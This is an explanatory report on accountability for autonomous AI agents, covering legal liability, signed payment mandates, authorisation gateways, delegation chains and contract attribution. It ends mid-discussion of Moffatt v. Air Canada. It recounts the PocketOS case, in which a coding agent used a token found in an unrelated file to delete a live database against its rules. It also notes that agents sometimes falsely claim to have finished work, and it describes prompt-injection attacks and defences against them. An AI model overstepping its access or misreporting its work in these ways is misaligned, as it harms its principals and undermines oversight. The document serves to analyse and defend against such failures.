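# Accountability for results delivered by autonomous AI agents: contracts, verification and contribution tracking

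## What it means to answer for an agent's work

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. A company might tell an agent to repair a program, book freight or handle a customer's complaint. The agent then works out the steps, uses the tools available to it (a browser, a payment system, another agent) and reports back. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes this as delegation, in which the user transfers the authority to carry out a task and much of the discretion over how to do it, because a short instruction in ordinary language leaves the method open. The paper cites figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that users delegated a task in 27% of interactions with its coding agent in January 2025 and in 39% by that August.

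Accountability for an agent's work is a duty to explain the result and bear consequences for it. When a person does a job badly, this duty clearly falls first on that person. Software cannot hold duties, so accountability for an agent's work must fall on some of the people and companies involved with the agent. A complaint about "the AI" usually does not contain enough facts to determine which of them are accountable, and for what.

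### The parties around an agent

The developer builds the model or the agent, the vendor sells the agent's work as a service, and the deployer puts the agent to use. One company can be all three. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The counterparty is whoever the agent deals with, such as a shop, a supplier, a cloud provider or another agent. When an agent passes part of a job to a second agent, which may pass part of it on again, the hand-overs form a delegation chain.

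Lawyers have long used the word "agent" differently. As *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another, the legal agent, will act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent consents. Software does not fit this definition because it is not a person and cannot consent.

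The relationship is also structured differently. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues contrast the two-sided relationship between a client and, say, a broker with the many parties that shape an AI agent's behaviour. One company trains the model, another may host it, a third builds an application around it, and the user then makes a request without seeing most of what the others did. Outsiders can also influence the agent by planting instructions in a document it will read. Human arrangements involve intermediaries too, as Cheong and colleagues concede, but the law treats each link in them as a relationship between two parties, with duties between them.

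Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. Whoever delegates a job (the principal) usually knows less about how it is going than whoever does it, and the two may want different things. Jensen and Meckling (1976) divided the resulting cost into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the other side spends on giving assurances ("bonding"), and the residual loss, which is the value still lost because decisions differ from those the principal would have made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to AI agents and finds two gaps. The principal cannot specify the objective completely, so an agent told to resolve tickets quickly may close them unresolved, and the agent takes in material the principal never sees, such as a seller's web page. Wider permissions save on monitoring but raise the residual loss. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*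 (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero hold that most present agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they expect this to change once agents act for many users and firms that do not know one another's aims. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on software that acts at great speed and makes decisions people cannot readily interpret.

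### Four separate questions

After a failure, people ask whose fault it was. That runs together four questions, and each needs its own evidence.

Whether an action was authorised depends on what the principal permitted, and permissions are often vague. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, whether it must report or ask for consent along the way, or whether it may pass work to others.

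Checking whether the work was done means comparing the result with what the parties agreed. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the effort required varies greatly with the task: software can check a mathematical proof, whereas open-ended research needs either expensive human review or a lot of trust. The agent's own report is weak evidence, since agents sometimes claim to have finished work that they have not. Users can't count on noticing the problems themselves either. The 73 experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed tended to rate more severe failures as harder to notice.

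Answering for a result involves establishing who or what caused it. Whether the agent stayed within its authority doesn't settle this, because an agent can cause a loss while acting within its authority, or exceed it and do no harm. Finding the cause means reconstructing the steps that led to the result. This is hard when many actors shape an agent's behaviour and few leave traceable evidence of their part in it, as Cheong and colleagues observe.

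Contracts, statutes and courts determine who must pay for harm, and that need not be whoever caused it. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness at work, and an insurer pays for accidents in which it had no part.

### Why the agent cannot be the one who pays

Liability, a legal duty to compensate for a loss or pay a penalty, is one form of accountability. A vendor is also held to account when it loses a customer or has to explain itself to a regulator, even if it pays nothing.

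A human legal agent can be personally liable. Under the Restatement, as Cheong and colleagues summarise it, a legal agent who breaches a duty owes the principal compensation and may have to hand over any profit from the breach. Outsiders can also sue the legal agent for wrongs such as negligence or fraud, even when the legal agent acted within the authority given. A software agent cannot be the defendant in such claims. It has no assets from which a court could order payment and no reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability cannot deter it. A penalty can change its behaviour only by giving a developer, vendor or deployer a reason to alter or restrict it.

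The law in several places is now explicit on this point. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. The Taskforce is supported by the Ministry of Justice and clarifies how English law applies to new technology, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the statement's reasoning, an AI system cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. Vicarious liability, the rule that makes one person answer for another's wrong, cannot arise from the acts of an AI tool either, because it requires the other person to be liable. Liability can therefore fall only on the people and companies who made, sold or used the system. The statement does not bind courts, though Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive.

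The US states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI has no legal personhood, and more states have bills pending. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such laws as premature and too categorical. Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that, since 1 January 2026, a company in California can no longer defend itself by arguing that the AI system, rather than the company, caused the harm.

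Companies are legal persons because statutes make them so, and a statute could also let an agent hold funds and be sued. The practical objection is that a developer could give the agent very little money and then direct injured parties to it, which would leave them worse off than they are now.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task. The founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

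The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. In an unrelated file it found an access token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took a single request and nine seconds, and Railway's interface required no confirmation. This also deleted the backups, Crane wrote, because Railway kept them on the same volume; the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

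Railway then recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026), and Railway confirmed it to Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*).

Every kind of party was involved. Anthropic had developed the model, and the company behind Cursor had developed and sold the agent. PocketOS was both deployer and principal. Railway was the counterparty that received the request. The rental firms had no dealings with the agent but suffered much of the disruption. Crane blamed Cursor, whose documentation describes guardrails against destructive actions, but thought Railway's failures were arguably worse. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that many users on X thought PocketOS could be just as much to blame. Tom's Hardware had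 seen no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

Nobody at PocketOS had asked for the deletion. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's article, separates two layers of authority, arguing that the agent broke its written instructions but never exceeded the access it had. Whether it broke those instructions is a matter of interpretation, because the rule its output later quoted forbids destructive "git" commands, which act on a store of program code, unless the user requests them. It is sensible to read that rule as also covering a request to a cloud provider. Brinsa also reports a September 2026 speech by Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. The speech has no legal force, and PocketOS fits Ferguson's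 description only in part, because the agent had the access it used but had not been told to delete anything.

The two companies gave different accounts of how far a Railway token's access could be limited. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so one he had made for managing web domains could also delete a database. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and says that Crane's had the widest scope available. Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. The accounts clearly conflict over environments, but less so over operations, because apart from a login scheme for outside applications, Abdelwahab describes no token that would allow changes to domains and block deletions.

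The damage had a combination of causes. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the interface the agent used carried them out immediately. The same request would have done little or no lasting damage if that interface had also delayed deletions, if the token had been confined to staging, or if there had been no token on the disk. Railway has since added the delay to that interface. Tomašev and colleagues give deleting a database as an example of an irreversible task, which calls for stricter limits on authority than a reversible one. Railway's change makes such a deletion reversible for at least two days.

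Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent listed the rules it had violated and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane published this reply as a confession. Live Science cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the preceding conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. The reply may be accurate, but the agent wrote it afterwards, on request, and investigators can check the deletion request and the token's permissions without it.

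Crane had contacted a lawyer before the data was recovered. The recovery reduced the loss to a weekend of disruption and the work of rebuilding records, but it did not settle who should compensate whom for that loss.

### Three thousand invoices

The PocketOS case involved one agent and one request. Many commercial jobs involve a budget, a contract and several agents. Suppose a wholesaler hires a vendor's agent to match each of 3,000 supplier invoices to an order and a delivery, and to pay what is owed, up to 200,000 euros. The agent delegates the reading and matching to other agents, makes the payments and reports that the job is done. But 40 suppliers have been paid twice. The wholesaler is the principal and the deployer, and the suppliers are the counterparties. The vendor may have built its agent on another developer's model, and the agents that read and matched the invoices may belong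 to still other companies.

Whether the payments were authorised depends on the mandate in force when they were made, which is the signed record of what the agent was allowed to do. If the total stayed under 200,000 euros even with the duplicates, the agent broke no spending limit, but permission to pay what is owed hardly covers paying a debt that the wholesaler has already settled. The mandate should also show whether the agent was allowed to pass work to others.

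To decide whether the work was done, the wholesaler and the vendor need to apply an acceptance test (a check they agreed on beforehand) to bank and ledger records. The result depends on how the test is worded, even though the agent's report that it had finished is the same either way. If every supplier must have received at least what it was owed, the duplicates do not count against the job, but if every supplier must have received exactly what it was owed, there are 40 failures.

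The cause lies somewhere in the hand-overs. A supplier may have sent one invoice by email and again on paper, and the reading agent may have recorded it under two slightly different numbers. The matching agent may have paired two copies with the same order and flagged neither. The paying agent may have repeated a transfer after the bank's system was slow to respond, or the wholesaler may have supplied some of the files twice. An investigator can tell these causes apart only with a record of what each agent received and returned.

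Who must pay depends first on how much money is missing. The suppliers have the money, and if 35 of them return it, the loss is five overpayments plus the cost of recovering the others. The contract determines who is responsible for that loss, and where the contract doesn't cover it, the general rules of liability apply. Tracing the error to the reading agent would not by itself make that agent's provider liable to the wholesaler, because the wholesaler may have a contract only with the vendor.

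## Granting authority to an agent and recording its limits

An agent can act on an instruction such as "pay what we owe", but a bank cannot check a transfer against it. The bank does not know whether the instruction came from the company, whether the company chose this agent, or how much the company meant to spend. To make the agent's authority checkable, someone has to write it down in terms that a program can compare with a proposed action.

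Granting authority to an agent starts with identifying the principal and the agent. Each holds a secret key for signing and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The principal then states which actions the agent may take, up to what amount, with which counterparties and until when. A program can test whether a transfer is below 500 euros and goes to a listed supplier, but it needs a definition of "reasonable" to test whether a price is reasonable. The principal signs the finished text, which makes it a mandate. The signature lets others confirm that the holder of the key approved the text and that nobody has altered it since. Whoever controls the money or the data then compares each action with the mandate before carrying it out. This check has to happen outside the agent, because a faulty agent may also check its own actions badly.

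The access token in the PocketOS case identified an account but set hardly any such limits.

### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies these steps to shopping. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards. According to the FIDO Alliance, a key addition in the current version, 0.2, is support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is absent.

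AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for buying one pair of limited-edition sneakers from one shop, for at most $200, within an hour. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate is for the shop and lists the acceptable goods and sellers. The payment mandate is for the companies that handle the money and gives the maximum amount and the permitted payee. Both are "open" because no particular order exists yet. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows the mandates to the user, obtains the user's consent (by fingerprint, for example) and signs them. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the agent's secret key.

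The agent then finds the sneakers at $199, and the shop signs a description of the order. The agent signs two "closed" mandates that apply only to this order, one for payment and one for checkout. Each contains a hash of the order, a short fingerprint that changes if the text is altered. The credential provider, which might be the digital wallet holding the user's card, compares the closed payment mandate with the open one and releases a payment token if they agree. The shop compares the checkout mandates in the same way, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order. The agent then receives signed receipts. If a checker doesn't recognise a limit, it must treat that limit as failed, and the shop can then ask the user to approve the order directly.

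AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to carry out all of these checks. It treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the grounds that preventing prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that an agent reads, is infeasible. A misled shopping agent could still choose badly among the permitted goods, but it could not spend $300 or pay a different shop.

The mandates and receipts are also meant to serve as evidence in a dispute. How much they prove depends on whose key represents the user. In one of AP2's two models, the user holds a credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs on the user's behalf after obtaining consent. The second model is simpler, but if the user later denies having agreed, the main evidence is a signature made by the company with the most to lose. AP2's stated aim is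 to supply evidence that payment networks can use to develop their own rules, and it does not decide who bears a loss.

Mastercard's counterpart is Verifiable Intent, which it introduced with Google and has published as open source. According to the FIDO Alliance, Verifiable Intent links the consumer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in a single tamper-resistant record. Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are working to make agent protocols interoperable, according to McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026).

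A limit on total spending over time is harder to check than a limit on one purchase. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases may stay within the limit and the fourth may exceed it, although the card is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. AP2 has a budget limit, but the checker must add up all earlier payments under the mandate, and two wallets that don't share records would each have only part of the total. EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind the EMV card specifications, published a draft framework on 1 September that would add shared "Intent Services" for companies involved in a payment to register a consumer's instructions and look up their current state. The draft was open for comment until 30 September and is a foundation for possible specifications.

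### A gateway outside the agent

Many agent actions, such as reading files, running commands and sending email, involve no payment. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks such actions before they happen. It runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, so a hijacked agent cannot read or rewrite the gateway's policy.

Each user shares a secret key with the gateway. When the user sends a message, their software computes a code from the key, a hash of the message, the user and session identifiers, a timestamp, and a single-use random number. The gateway recomputes the code to verify the message. It also rejects timestamps more than five minutes off and random numbers it has seen before, so an attacker cannot replay a recorded message. For every action it requests, the agent must include the identifier of the latest verified message. The gateway looks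 up who sent that message and applies that person's policy, which covers the tools their role allows, the acceptable file paths, web addresses and recipients, and the rate of use. The gateway never takes authority from the content of a message, so a line in a document claiming that the owner has approved something has no effect. The gateway can also hold passwords and access tokens and supply them only after it has allowed an action.

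Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios. Without the gateway, the models tested in full refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway, no attack succeeded on any model, and each decision added at most 0.03 milliseconds. The scenarios came from the same collection of incidents that had motivated the design, so this result mainly confirms that the gateway enforces its rules. AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, is a more independent test. On its banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven actions that attackers had induced, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a first-time recipient. Any principal who restricts payments to known recipients will have legitimate payments to new recipients blocked in the same way.

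The gateway can only check actions that pass through it. Kodathala tested two agent systems with their built-in tools for commands, files and the web left on, and the model used those tools without going through the gateway. At PocketOS, a gateway would have helped only if the company had also removed the Railway token from the disk and blocked the agent's direct route to Railway.

The gateway holds the same key as the user, so whoever runs the gateway could produce the same codes. A valid code lets the gateway confirm that the user sent a message, but it would not prove this to a court if the user accused the operator of inventing the message. AP2's signatures avoid this problem where only the user's side holds the signing key.

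### Narrowing authority along a chain

In the invoice job, the vendor's agent delegates the reading and matching to other agents. If it shares its own credentials with them, an agent assigned to read scanned invoices can also send money. Each time an agent delegates work, it should therefore pass on less authority than it has.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) expresses this with sets. Let C₀ be the set of actions the principal permits, and let C₁, C₂ and so on be the sets permitted at successive hand-overs. The last agent's authority is the intersection C₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ, the actions that appear in every set. Suppose the wholesaler permits reading invoices, reading the ledger and paying suppliers, and the vendor's agent gives the reading agent access to invoices and the web. The reading agent can then only read invoices. It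 cannot pay suppliers because the vendor's agent did not pass on that permission, and it cannot browse the web because the wholesaler never granted that permission. Tallam presents this as an answer to the "confused deputy", a program with wide powers that a less privileged party tricks into misusing them. The deputy may still be tricked, but it can take only the actions permitted at every step of the chain.

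Common access standards do not narrow authority in this way by themselves. One such standard is OAuth, which is behind many of the buttons that let one application use another on a person's behalf. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth's token exchange can record who acted for whom, but that nothing in the infrastructure computes a smaller permission at each step. That record would help an investigator afterwards, but it would not stop the reading agent from paying.

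*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system in which each agent delegates authority by signing a token for the next. The system rejects as malformed any request that would widen that authority. Before each action, the verifier traces the chain from the last token back to the original, checking that every signature is valid, that each token stays within its parent's limits, and that no link has been revoked. Because the verifier repeats these checks each time instead of relying on earlier results, revoking one link cuts off every agent beyond it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) limits the length of the chain with a number K, where K=0 forbids the agent to pass on any authority and K=1 permits one further hand-over.

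*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states a theorem that delegation cannot enlarge the original grant, as long as every hand-over only narrows it and a checkpoint verifies each credential. The practical difficulty is meeting these conditions. A credential must contain the actual limits, because a checkpoint cannot evaluate a payment against a label such as "payments". Agents that draw on the same budget must also reserve money before spending it. Otherwise the vendor's agent could authorize each of two paying agents to spend 150,000 of the wholesaler's 200,000 euros. Each hand-over would narrow the authority, but together the agents could spend 300,000 euros.

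Speed does not seem to be an obstacle. The same paper cites a technical report on another system, cA2A, which checked 5,400 generated delegation chains and took about 0.22 milliseconds per hand-over. These tests don't show whether companies will write sensible limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that the proposals agree on narrowing, but cautions that this is a design intuition shared by a few early sources and not yet a settled consensus. Version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover handing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so the invoice job would need a second system for its chain.

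### Choosing what to delegate, and who vouches for it

A narrow mandate can still cover a task whose result nobody can check. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a February 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev and colleagues, lists eleven characteristics of a task that should shape how a principal delegates it. Of these, verifiability and reversibility bear most directly on accountability.

The paper proposes "contract-first decomposition" for results that are hard to verify. The delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece has a suitable test. It is hard to judge whether an agent has correctly matched and paid 3,000 invoices, but anyone can check whether one invoice matches one order. The duplicate payments show a weakness in this approach. Two copies of an invoice may each match the order, so the error appears only when someone compares the two matches. A job that is split up therefore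 also needs at least one test of the whole.

Reversibility affects how much freedom an agent should have. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to undo. For high-stakes tasks, they would grant access only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate. If reversible work fails, the system may assign it to another agent, but it should stop the job or bring in a person when the failed work is irreversible and critical.

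Irreversible tasks also need stricter "liability firebreaks". The term suggests a point in a delegation chain where responsibility stops being passed on. For instance, one party might accept responsibility for everything beyond that point, or the job might halt until a person renews the authority. The parties would have to put either arrangement in their contracts, because an agent cannot accept liability itself.

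In long chains, the principal also often cannot observe the agents at the far end. Agent A may have a contract with B, and B with C, but A has no contract with C, and B may not want to reveal its supplier. The paper's solution is accountability by attestation. B monitors C, signs a summary of C's work (the task completed, a quality score, the computing time used) and sends it to A. A checks B's ability to monitor C, for example by requiring a trusted third party to certify B's monitoring, and doesn't check C's work directly.

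B's signature proves that B made the report and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the report is true. B has a reason to rate C's work highly if B's own payment depends on it. Certification helps with incompetence more than with this conflict of interest. A would be in a stronger position if it could occasionally inspect a sample of C's work. The framework is a proposal, and the paper supports it with research on human organisations and existing technical tools but reports no experiments of its own.

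### What a valid mandate cannot settle

In one of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The number of tickets and the price translate directly into limits, but "close to the main stage" does not, because version 0.2 defines checkout limits only for permitted sellers and acceptable items. The agent has to decide which tickets count as close and list them. If the user signs a list that includes seats at the back, the mandate is valid even though those seats don't match the request. To catch this, AP2 has the agent state its understanding of the task before the user signs, which works if the user reads it carefully.

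Such misunderstandings can spread along a chain of agents. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisational research for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. They argue that current agents comply with anything that does not trigger a safety rule, so each agent passes the misunderstanding to the next. They want agents to stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous.

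An action can also stay within every limit yet defeat the purpose, such as paying a supplier twice in the invoice job. Tallam examines sequences in which each step is permitted. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential records and to send messages to outsiders, but doing one after the other leaks the records. He proposes a checker that records earlier actions in the session and can then block the message. This works for combinations that somebody anticipated. Kodathala acknowledges that under aiAuthZ, permitted calls can still add up to an unwanted result.

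*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) analyses version 0.2 of AP2 and concludes that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a transaction reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated what the agent read beforehand. The signatures protect the transaction data once that data exists, but not the messages and tool results that shaped the purchase.

This could happen at the wholesaler through invoice fraud, in which a criminal sends an invoice in a real supplier's name but with a new bank account. If the mandate identifies suppliers only by name, the payment passes. AP2's record of a merchant contains an identifier, a name and optionally a website, so a mandate for invoices would need to add the account number. The criminal's account could also get into the mandate itself. In AP2 the agent drafts the mandate for the principal to approve, and if it compiled the list of payees from incoming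 invoices, it could include that account before anyone signed.

The mandate is still useful in all of these cases because it records what the principal signed, which leaves less to dispute. It does not establish what the principal meant, or whether an act outside its limits still legally binds the principal.

### Human approval as evidence

One response to these gaps is to have a person approve each action. An approval is evidence that the principal wanted the result, but its strength depends on what the person could see and do.

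The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this because the operator absorbs blame and so protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

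An accounts clerk who had to approve all 3,000 payments would need eight hours and twenty minutes at ten seconds each, and ten seconds is not long enough to open an invoice, an order and a delivery note. The clerk would soon be approving payments without checking them, and the log would show 3,000 approvals under the clerk's name. The vendor could then use those approvals to argue that the wholesaler had accepted every payment.

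Human approval can still plausibly work when it is rare and informed. Tomašev and colleagues offer some support for both conditions, noting that checking long records and switching between tasks make people worse at finding errors, that a supervisor can oversee only so many agents without fatigue, and that approval belongs mainly in high-stakes cases. AP2's mode for users who are present partly ensures that approval is informed, since the user sees the exact order on a screen that the agent does not control. Neither source measures how many errors such approvers catch, so a company relying on human approval should test its own approvers, for example by adding a few known duplicates to the queue.

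An approval is therefore worth recording with what was on the screen, how long the person had to decide and whether they could realistically have refused. If the clerk could see an earlier payment for the same order and approved the second one anyway, it is fair to hold the wholesaler to that decision. If the screen showed only a supplier's name and an amount, whoever designed the screen bears more of the responsibility.

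### A mandate for the invoice job

The wholesaler's mandate could look like this. All figures except the 200,000 euro limit are illustrative. With 3,000 invoices, that limit allows an average of about 67 euros per invoice.

| Term | What the mandate provides | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The wholesaler, signing through its finance director, authorises the vendor's agent, identified by its public key | The bank |
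| Actions | Read invoices, orders and delivery records; pay suppliers. The agent may not add suppliers or change their bank details | The wholesaler's gateway |
| Payees | Suppliers in the wholesaler's own register on the day of signing, each with an account number | The bank |
| Amounts | 200,000 euros in total; 500 euros per payment without approval | The bank, which keeps the running total |
| Condition for each payment | Total payments against an order may not exceed the value of the goods delivered under it | The wholesaler's ledger |
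| Hand-overs | One further hand-over, for reading and matching only | The gateway |
| Approval | The accounts manager decides on larger payments and on mismatches, and sees the invoice, order, delivery record and earlier payments | The gateway |
| Validity | Fourteen days, unless the wholesaler revokes it sooner | The bank and the gateway |

This borrows AP2's structure but is not an AP2 mandate, because AP2 ties each payment to an order that the merchant has signed, and suppliers' invoices do not usually come in that form. AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, but the example beside the definition shows 100.50 dollars, and the example for a total budget shows 1000.00. If a wholesaler wrote a budget of 200,000 euros in cents, as 20,000,000, a bank could read it as twenty million euros.

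The limit on payments against an order does the most to prevent the 40 duplicates. AP2 has no such limit built in. It lets others define new limits, but a bank that doesn't recognise a limit must refuse the payment, so the table assigns this check to the wholesaler's ledger. The ledger would block a second payment if a supplier sent one invoice twice and the matching agent paired both copies with the same order. It would also block a transfer that the paying agent repeated because the bank was slow, provided the ledger records each payment when the agent requests it rather than when the bank confirms it.

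The ledger would not catch a duplicate that the matching agent had paired with a different, unpaid order from the same supplier. Paying it would satisfy every line of the mandate. Someone would probably notice the mistake only when the genuine invoice for the second order arrived and the ledger blocked its payment.

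## When an agent's promises bind the people behind it

A mandate records what an agent may do, but a counterparty can still receive an order that exceeds it. Suppose a manufacturer wants 100 valves at 20 euros each, and its purchasing agent orders 1,000. The seller's system accepts within a second. The manufacturer objects that nobody there agreed to spend 20,000 euros, and the seller answers that it received an ordinary order from a customer's system.

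Courts generally judge whether someone has agreed to a contract by how their words and conduct would look to a reasonable person on the other side. A company that sets up a program to send orders appears to be placing those orders itself. According to Kern's *From Code to Consent* (2026), no German statute covers the matter, and the prevailing opinion there treats an AI system as its user's tool. Supporters of this view infer the user's intention from the decision to put the system into service, which they say shows a general willingness to make contracts through it. This reasoning works well for a program that reorders stock whenever fewer than 50 items are left, but it is less convincing when the order surprises the user.

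### Electronic agents in US law

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review at the time. The term does not make the program a legal agent. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers the definition broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Under the Act, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The firm notes that this condition leaves courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate. The Act alone would therefore not settle the dispute over the valves.

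Nearly every US state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute that the Uniform Law Commission completed in 1999. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. According to the official comments, the output of a program, which the Act calls an "electronic agent", can meet this test because the program is a tool, and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset rules, but they foresaw that autonomous ones might appear during the Act's lifetime and expected courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

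Under Section 10 of UETA, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid the transaction if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. This gives online shops a good reason to show a confirmation page. The rule does not help the manufacturer, whose own agent made the mistake.

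Another rule in section 10 might help the manufacturer. If the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting changes or errors and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have detected by following it. An official comment gives the example of a buyer whose system changes an order for 100 widgets into one for 1,000. So if the manufacturer and the seller had agreed that each side would check unusual quantities, and only the seller skipped the check, the manufacturer could escape the larger order. Without such an agreement, the ordinary law of mistake applies. US courts can release a party from a contract it made because of a serious mistake if, for example, the other side had reason to know of it.

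### The UNCITRAL Model Law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a text for legislatures to enact and has no legal force of its own. The ten articles, published with a guide to the drafters' reasoning (UNCITRAL, 2025), cover any computer system that can act without a person's review, whether or not its output is predictable.

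Under Article 5, a court may not deny effect to a contract, or to an action such as an offer or the rejection of an insurance claim, solely because no natural person reviewed it. A court may still deny effect on other grounds, such as when an agent signed a contract that requires a human signature.

Article 7 determines whose action it was. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for this, such as in a framework contract or a trading platform's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The UNCITRAL guide lists factors for identifying this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited from the action. The user does not have to know about the individual operation, and cannot avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

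The user in this sense may be acting for someone else. In the invoice job, a court might find that the vendor used the agent to make the payments, since the vendor ran it. The court would then apply ordinary agency law between the two companies, which Article 7 leaves in place, to decide whether the vendor's conduct binds the wholesaler. Article 7 also leaves open any claim a user may have against the company that supplied the system.

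Article 7 determines to whom an action is attributed, and other law determines what that person owes. Under Article 10, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system. The drafters meant this to include breach of contract, so a seller whose agent fails to ship the goods is in the same position as one whose clerk forgets to ship them.

Article 8 is optional. It starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of its system's output, and makes an exception. The other party may not rely on an action if two conditions hold:

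- the party to whom the action belongs could not reasonably have expected it; and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The exception covers programming errors, transmission errors, interference by outsiders, and surprising results from systems that work as designed. It does not cover a person's own typing error. The parties can contract out of it, and the UNCITRAL guide encourages them to agree in advance on how to treat unexpected outputs.

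No state appears to have enacted the Model Law yet. The overview of enactments in UNCITRAL (2026), dated 13 April, covers eleven other model laws, the latest from 2022, but not this one. It also omits a few earlier model laws, so its silence on this one does not prove that no state has enacted it. By comparison, Kern counts 86 countries that have adopted all or part of the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a new Commonwealth model law that aims to make the later texts easier to adopt. For now, Articles 7 and 8 are best read as a careful statement of how the question could be answered, and a court would have to decide the valve dispute under national law.

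National laws differ. Kern explains that the United Arab Emirates gives legal capacity to "modern technological means" used in trade, but holds the business owner liable for what the technology does. Kern also points out that a party to a cross-border deal may invoke its own country's law to argue that it never agreed. An order that binds the buyer at home could therefore fail because the seller's law does not recognise it.

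### The chatbot's promise in Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt was looking for flights after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's website chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, which did not allow passengers to claim the reduced fare after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied within the time limit, but the airline refused the claim.

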